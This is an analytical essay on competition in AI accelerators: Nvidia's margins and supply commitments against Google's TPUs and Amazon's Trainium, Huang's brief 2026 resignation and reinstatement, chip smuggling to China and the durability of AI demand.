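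These results disprove Huang's broadest claim, but they don't show that most customers should switch. The costs came from SemiAnalysis' own TCO model, and Google's TPU software was still in private testing. Engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning it for this first AI model. A customer with a different model might have to wait for Google to tune the software again or pay for that work itself.

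Huang also replied that Anthropic accounted for "100%" of the growth in both TPUs and Trainium. He was exaggerating about TPUs, since Google trains Gemini on them and SemiAnalysis expects Anthropic to overtake Google's own AI lab as a user only by 2029. But he was right that demand for custom chips from outside the companies that design them depended heavily on one customer.

### Amazon's low-cost approach

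Amazon goes further than Google in cutting out other companies' profits. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball, Chu et al., 2025), another SemiAnalysis study, compares its approach to Amazon Basics, the company's range of cheap household goods. Amazon designs the front end of the chip itself and buys the components for most of its chips directly. Its design partners, Alchip and Marvell, earn much less than Broadcom does for similar work. Huang's argument about 65% margins therefore applies poorly to Trainium.

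Amazon also avoids committing itself to one expensive design. It planned to use three network switches over Trainium3's life, starting with one that was available quickly and moving to faster ones later. Most of the systems due in 2026 link 64 chips across two air-cooled racks, while a larger, liquid-cooled version links 144. Some of the racks let technicians replace a switch while the chips keep working, whereas operators of Nvidia's equivalent have to clear the whole rack first. Each Trainium chip may give customers less speed, but Amazon cares about speed only in relation to total cost of ownership (TCO).

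Patel and colleagues still expected Nvidia to stay ahead if it kept speeding up its development. Trainium was hard to use without Anthropic's expertise. Anthropic wrote all its own kernels for the chip, but most researchers would want a mode that treats eight of the chip's cores as one. Amazon didn't plan to support that mode until mid-2026. Amazon was also releasing much of its software as open source, hoping outside developers would improve it as they had improved CUDA's libraries.

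Nvidia may be giving Amazon a discount. Amazon will use Nvidia's NVLink to connect one version of its next chip, Trainium4. According to the study, Amazon probably won't pay Nvidia's usual margin of about 75% for NVLink, because Nvidia wants to keep its place in Amazon's systems even when Amazon supplies the accelerator.

Like Nvidia, Amazon has used investments to win customers. It had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Anthropic generated most of the demand for Trainium2. In November 2025 OpenAI signed its first large contract with Amazon's cloud, worth $38 billion, but it was for Nvidia GPUs. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which in turn committed to using two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. That would make Trainium less dependent on Anthropic.

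### Nvidia's margins

If competition were forcing Nvidia to cut its prices, its gross margin should have fallen. Nvidia's 2025 results and those that Nvidia published in November 2026 show little sign of this:

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | 72.4% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% |
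| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |

But Nvidia expected a margin of only 71% to 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing. A fall from 74.8% to 71.5% could result from a price cut of about 12% or a 13% rise in production costs, and the margin alone can't show which.

Higher costs seem more likely. Memory had become scarce and expensive, and Huang had said in April that Nvidia sticks to its quoted prices even when demand soars. If it still did, it would have to absorb at least some of the extra cost. Nvidia was also starting to ship Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, and new systems are often expensive to make at first. Nvidia didn't seem to be losing customers. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, and it raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next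 financial year from 70% to 75%, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*.

A discount that Nvidia gave through an investment would not show up in its gross margin, but the reported investments are too small to lower the margin much. If the whole $40 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic were counted as a discount on sales in the last two quarters in the table, Nvidia's margin for those quarters would fall from about 75% to 69%, which is still very high for a hardware company. That assumption is very harsh, because Nvidia owns the shares.

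Competition is easier to see in Nvidia's mix of customers. The filing's figures imply that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71% in the year to October 2026, while sales to all other data-centre customers grew by 195%. The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from about 69% to 56%. Hyperscalers are the customers best able to use their own chips, so this shift is consistent with TPUs and Trainium taking some of Nvidia's potential sales. The growth of neoclouds, several of which Nvidia has helped to finance, could also have caused it.

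## 2026: scarce supply, Nvidia's leadership and control of frontier computing

By the end of 2025 O'Laughlin was talking more about who could deliver chips than about whose were best. On TBPN that December he reportedly said OpenAI had partnered with Amazon mainly for its data centres. According to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis's Doug O'Laughlin* (2025), a machine-generated summary, he expected Amazon to bring 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity online in 2026, while Oracle, CoreWeave and others struggled with construction delays and a lack of power. A rack of 72 GB200s draws 120 kilowatts, so one gigawatt can run roughly 600,000 of these GPUs, or fewer if it must also power the cooling.

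In December, O'Laughlin reportedly couldn't tell how OpenAI would use Amazon's Trainium chip. He thought Amazon appealed to OpenAI mainly because it had buildings and electricity, which OpenAI badly needed, and secondarily because it was offering to invest. If he was right, the chip itself had little to do with OpenAI's agreement two months later to use Trainium, which was one of the biggest wins for a custom chip.

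O'Laughlin spoke to TBPN again on 25 February 2026, as Nvidia reported its results. He reportedly said that TSMC had already promised all its capacity for N3 and N2, its most advanced processes, and for CoWoS, its advanced packaging. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *NVIDIA beats earnings estimates as Doug O'Laughlin flags GPU shortage* (2026), supply rather than demand limits Nvidia's growth.

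He thought ordinary processors might be an even worse bottleneck. AI developers needed them to simulate the environments in which models practise tasks, new applications also required them, and the servers companies had bought in 2020 and 2021 were due for replacement. Because TSMC had no spare capacity, he expected the extra orders to go to Intel. Six months earlier he had argued that Intel's factories were no real alternative because only its own designers could use them, but that objection matters much less for processors that Intel designs itself.

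### Why advance orders protect Nvidia

Nvidia reserves parts and factory space long before it sells the chips. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter of 2026, 卜 reported in *AI需求仍在狂飙！* ("AI Demand Is Still Surging!") for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. By November they had reached $390 billion. Most of the first increase was for memory. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원* ("Nvidia's Supply Commitments Reach 386 Trillion Won"), a Korean news agency report by 정 (2026), attributes it mainly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Nvidia's rivals depend on the same three companies for their HBM.

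Nvidia has made similar deals for less well-known parts. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes agreements with six suppliers that reserve capacity at nearly every stage of production through 2028. In November, Nvidia announced that the Taiwanese company Kinsus would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia's substrates, the small circuit boards under chips, more than 3.5 times. Nvidia's head of operations called the supply chain "a strategic advantage".

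Suppose suppliers can make enough memory for 10 million accelerators next year, and Nvidia has ordered enough for 6 million. Its rivals can build only 4 million between them. If customers want 5 million TPUs and Trainium chips because they are cheaper, the rivals will be a million chips short, and some customers will have to wait or pay Nvidia's price. The rivals may still have a 30% cost advantage, but they can't use it to take more of Nvidia's sales that year.

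This makes Nvidia's steady 75% gross margin harder to interpret. When every accelerator sells out, the margin may only mean that the alternatives sold out too, whereas it would normally suggest that customers had no good alternative.

Advance orders don't shut rivals out completely. Google and Amazon also place large orders, and some of Nvidia's money pays for capacity that wouldn't otherwise exist. Suppliers also have good reason to keep other customers, since relying on one buyer would leave them little power over prices.

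### Who decides where computing power goes

TSMC and the memory makers have the first control over supply, because their output limits how many accelerators anyone can have. They can also charge more when parts are scarce. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the next financial year. Its customers will therefore probably pay for some of the increase in costs.

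Nvidia then chooses who gets its chips. By November 2026 it was shipping Vera Rubin racks to Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and to two much smaller companies, the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer. Unlike the neoclouds, Google and Microsoft design their own accelerators and may one day need fewer of Nvidia's. Dylan Patel says Huang is funding neoclouds to create a "multipolar world", according to a summary of his interview with Sequoia. Presumably he means one in which a few hyperscalers can't dictate terms to Nvidia.

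SemiAnalysis has also claimed that neoclouds with Nvidia's backing avoid rival hardware. Nvidia wouldn't need to forbid them from buying it, because a neocloud that depends on Nvidia for scarce chips, and sometimes for capital, would be taking a serious risk if it gave half its data centre to AMD. But the neocloud may just be buying what its customers want to rent, so a data centre full of Nvidia GPUs isn't proof of pressure from Nvidia.

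Financing more neoclouds spreads ownership of computing power but doesn't necessarily create many independent customers. The same few companies are using much of that power. Wallstreetcn reported in September 2026 that Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for 85% of the $103 billion in contracts at Nscale, a neocloud. It also described Nvidia as the matchmaker in a $35 billion deal between Anthropic and Lambda, another neocloud.

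Hyperscalers have the most freedom of any buyer, because they can fill their data centres with their own chips or Nvidia's. AI labs mostly have to rent, but they can gain some control by learning to use several kinds of chip.

O'Laughlin reportedly saw two sensible strategies for a lab: commit to one kind of chip and get the most out of it, or use several kinds and bargain for lower prices. The second is harder to run, but it also lets the lab match its models to different chips, since some models need faster arithmetic and others need faster access to memory. His example was Anthropic, which uses GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. Yet in September 2026 Nvidia disclosed that Anthropic had also signed contracts worth more than $180 billion for 2.6 gigawatts of computing, presumably on Nvidia's hardware, with deliveries running to 2028. Anthropic was the lab best able to leave Nvidia but was still buying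 heavily, as one would expect if it couldn't get enough chips of any kind.

It is hard to measure how much computing power each kind of chip provides. Using Nvidia's revenue and reported prices, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the company had shipped 4.3 million Hopper GPUs (H100s and H200s) and 2.54 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding versions made for China. Huang's figures were 4 million and 3 million. A Blackwell has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so on Epoch's numbers Blackwell made up 37% of these GPUs but about 60% of their computing power a year after it went on sale. A company that gets the newest chips first can quickly overtake one with more but older chips.

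Comparisons with Google are even rougher because Google doesn't publish its TPU volumes. Epoch has to infer Google's spending from Broadcom's results and then estimate what each chip costs.

### Eleven days without Huang

On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor. The board expected customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption.

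In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, a much gloomier assessment published the same day, Patel, O'Laughlin and colleagues (2026) argued that Huang had built the company around himself, with about 60 people reporting directly to him. They thought this was one reason Nvidia moved so fast, since everyone changed course together once he had decided. He could also decide very late. A former executive told them that the GB200 design had come together closer to launch than probably anyone would have liked.

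The drawback was that nobody else had experience running the whole company. The two obvious internal candidates were Ian Buck, who created CUDA and runs the data-centre business, and Jonah Alben, who oversees GPU design. Patel and colleagues didn't think Buck could lead the hardware engineering, and even Alben doesn't control all of Nvidia's chip work. They doubted either could match Huang's mastery of the supply chain. An executive had told them earlier in the year that nobody really wanted the job.

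If access to parts now limits the whole industry, the most worrying effect of a change of chief executive at Nvidia would be on its supply chain. All three heads of O'Laughlin's hydra would survive the change, as would signed contracts with suppliers. But Nvidia might lose the person who decides how much to order years in advance and persuades suppliers to build it. The article's evidence for this is mostly interviews with unnamed insiders, so it is hard to judge how much of this work other people already do.

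On 23 November the board reinstated Huang. Nvidia said the vote was unanimous and that the board, after hearing from senior US officials, was confident his return posed no risk to national security. A committee of independent directors is still investigating, after press reports that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort.

Huang's quick return leaves the article's main claim untested. Nvidia published record results while he was away, but they covered a quarter that ended on 25 October, when he was still in charge. Eleven days is also far too short for problems such as a delayed chip or a lost supplier to become apparent. The board's reversal does suggest that the directors found him hard to replace, though he is 63 and they will eventually have to.

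### Chinese access to Nvidia's chips

Governments can overrule everyone else who allocates computing power. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China, but Chinese labs have been able to rent them in data centres abroad. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA), which had passed the House of Representatives, would extend export controls to this remote use.

Patel, O'Laughlin and colleagues expected Huang's departure to help the bill, which they thought was a mistake. They argued that when a Chinese lab rents GPUs outside China, the profits go to American companies, and the United States can monitor the lab's work and cut off its access almost instantly. In their view, such rentals also give China slightly less reason to use its own accelerators, and American start-ups benefit from the models and code that Chinese labs publish. The article also lists American companies'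 dependence on Chinese suppliers and engineers, although that is a reason to fear retaliation rather than a benefit of renting.

Those open models also help keep users on Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues called it an open secret that Nvidia helps Chinese labs optimise their work. In November Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

The security case for restricting access begins with the fact that a Chinese lab can train a model on 10,000 rented GPUs for three months and copy it home, where switching off the GPUs won't remove it. Cutting access works only if someone notices in time who the real customer is and what it is training, and a lab can hide that by renting through another company. The article says little about how this monitoring would work, which seems to me the weakest point in its argument.

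The authors didn't oppose all controls. They preferred something closer to the Biden administration's "diffusion" rule, which would have capped chip exports to most countries.

Their article also gives the other side some support, because SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up inside China. That could be as many as 1.5 million GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, or about 900,000 if all were in GB200 racks. The estimate comes from the firm's paid accelerator model, so outsiders can't check most of it.

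*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article that doesn't name O'Laughlin as an author, presented some of the evidence of smuggling on 4 December. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. The gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The prices are better evidence, because shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, more than servers bound for the United States and far more than ordinary servers.

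These public figures support only part of the estimate. Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. That would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, which, with eight GPUs per server, would draw roughly 0.2 to 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and private data, including data on re-exports from the United States, which the firm believes are the largest source.

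In its statement on Huang's return, Nvidia neither confirmed nor disputed the 1.5 gigawatts. It promised to keep cooperating with government investigations and announced a board committee on export controls and a search for a chief compliance officer. Nanos and colleagues also cite a report in Chosun Biz, a Korean business newspaper, that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

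On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency considers public comments. Nanos and colleagues present it as part of an escalation that Huang's return won't reverse. Banks have reportedly suspended loans for data centres in the region, and operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

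### Whether the demand will last

If a large share of Nvidia's chips has been going to China, some of its revenue is less secure than it looks. In *The NVIDIA Bubble*, Zitron (2026), a longstanding critic of AI spending, highlights an allegation by Culper Research that at least 20% of Nvidia's sales in its 2026 financial year, or more than $43 billion, came from selling through China. Culper is a short seller that makes money if Nvidia's shares fall, so it has an interest in a high figure.

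Nvidia's forecast is only partly reassuring. The company expects $130 billion of revenue in the quarter to January 2027, assuming no sales of data-centre accelerators to China. But a server that a Malaysian company buys and smuggles into China wouldn't count as a Chinese sale. The quarter is also a week longer than usual, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, after growth of 20% in the previous quarter. Companies often forecast cautiously, so Nvidia may well do better.

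O'Laughlin worried that suppliers were financing their customers. In October 2025 he argued that OpenAI was making itself too big to fail, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis's Doug O'Laughlin* (2025). OpenAI had tied Nvidia, AMD, SK Hynix and the major hyperscalers to itself through shares and purchase commitments, so they would all have a reason to rescue it if it ran out of money. Even purchases by partners such as Oracle counted towards OpenAI's AMD warrants. These ties give OpenAI some power over its suppliers, but they also make the companies hard to value separately, because valuing OpenAI requires a forecast of AMD's sales, which depend partly on OpenAI's purchases.

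Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion and owns $10 billion of shares. If the lab fails, the shares become worthless, and Nvidia is $2.5 billion worse off than if it had never made the deal. It can easily afford that loss. The greater danger is that it has also ordered parts for the chips it expected the lab to buy next.

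Nvidia spent about $29 billion making its products in the October quarter, so $390 billion of supply commitments would cover more than three years at that rate. It expects to grow fast enough to use the supply sooner. If demand fell, the orders that had kept rivals short of parts would become a burden. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which implies about $150 billion to customers.

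O'Laughlin didn't expect an early collapse. He reportedly compared October 2025 to September 1998, before the wildest phase of the dot-com boom, and noted that the biggest spenders had very little debt. Google had $56 billion more cash than debt, and Meta owed only $2.4 billion more than it held in cash. He thought the two could together borrow at least another $800 billion. A year later, Meta was selling new shares to raise money. Nvidia bought $3 billion of them, and Meta committed to using more of Nvidia's systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026).
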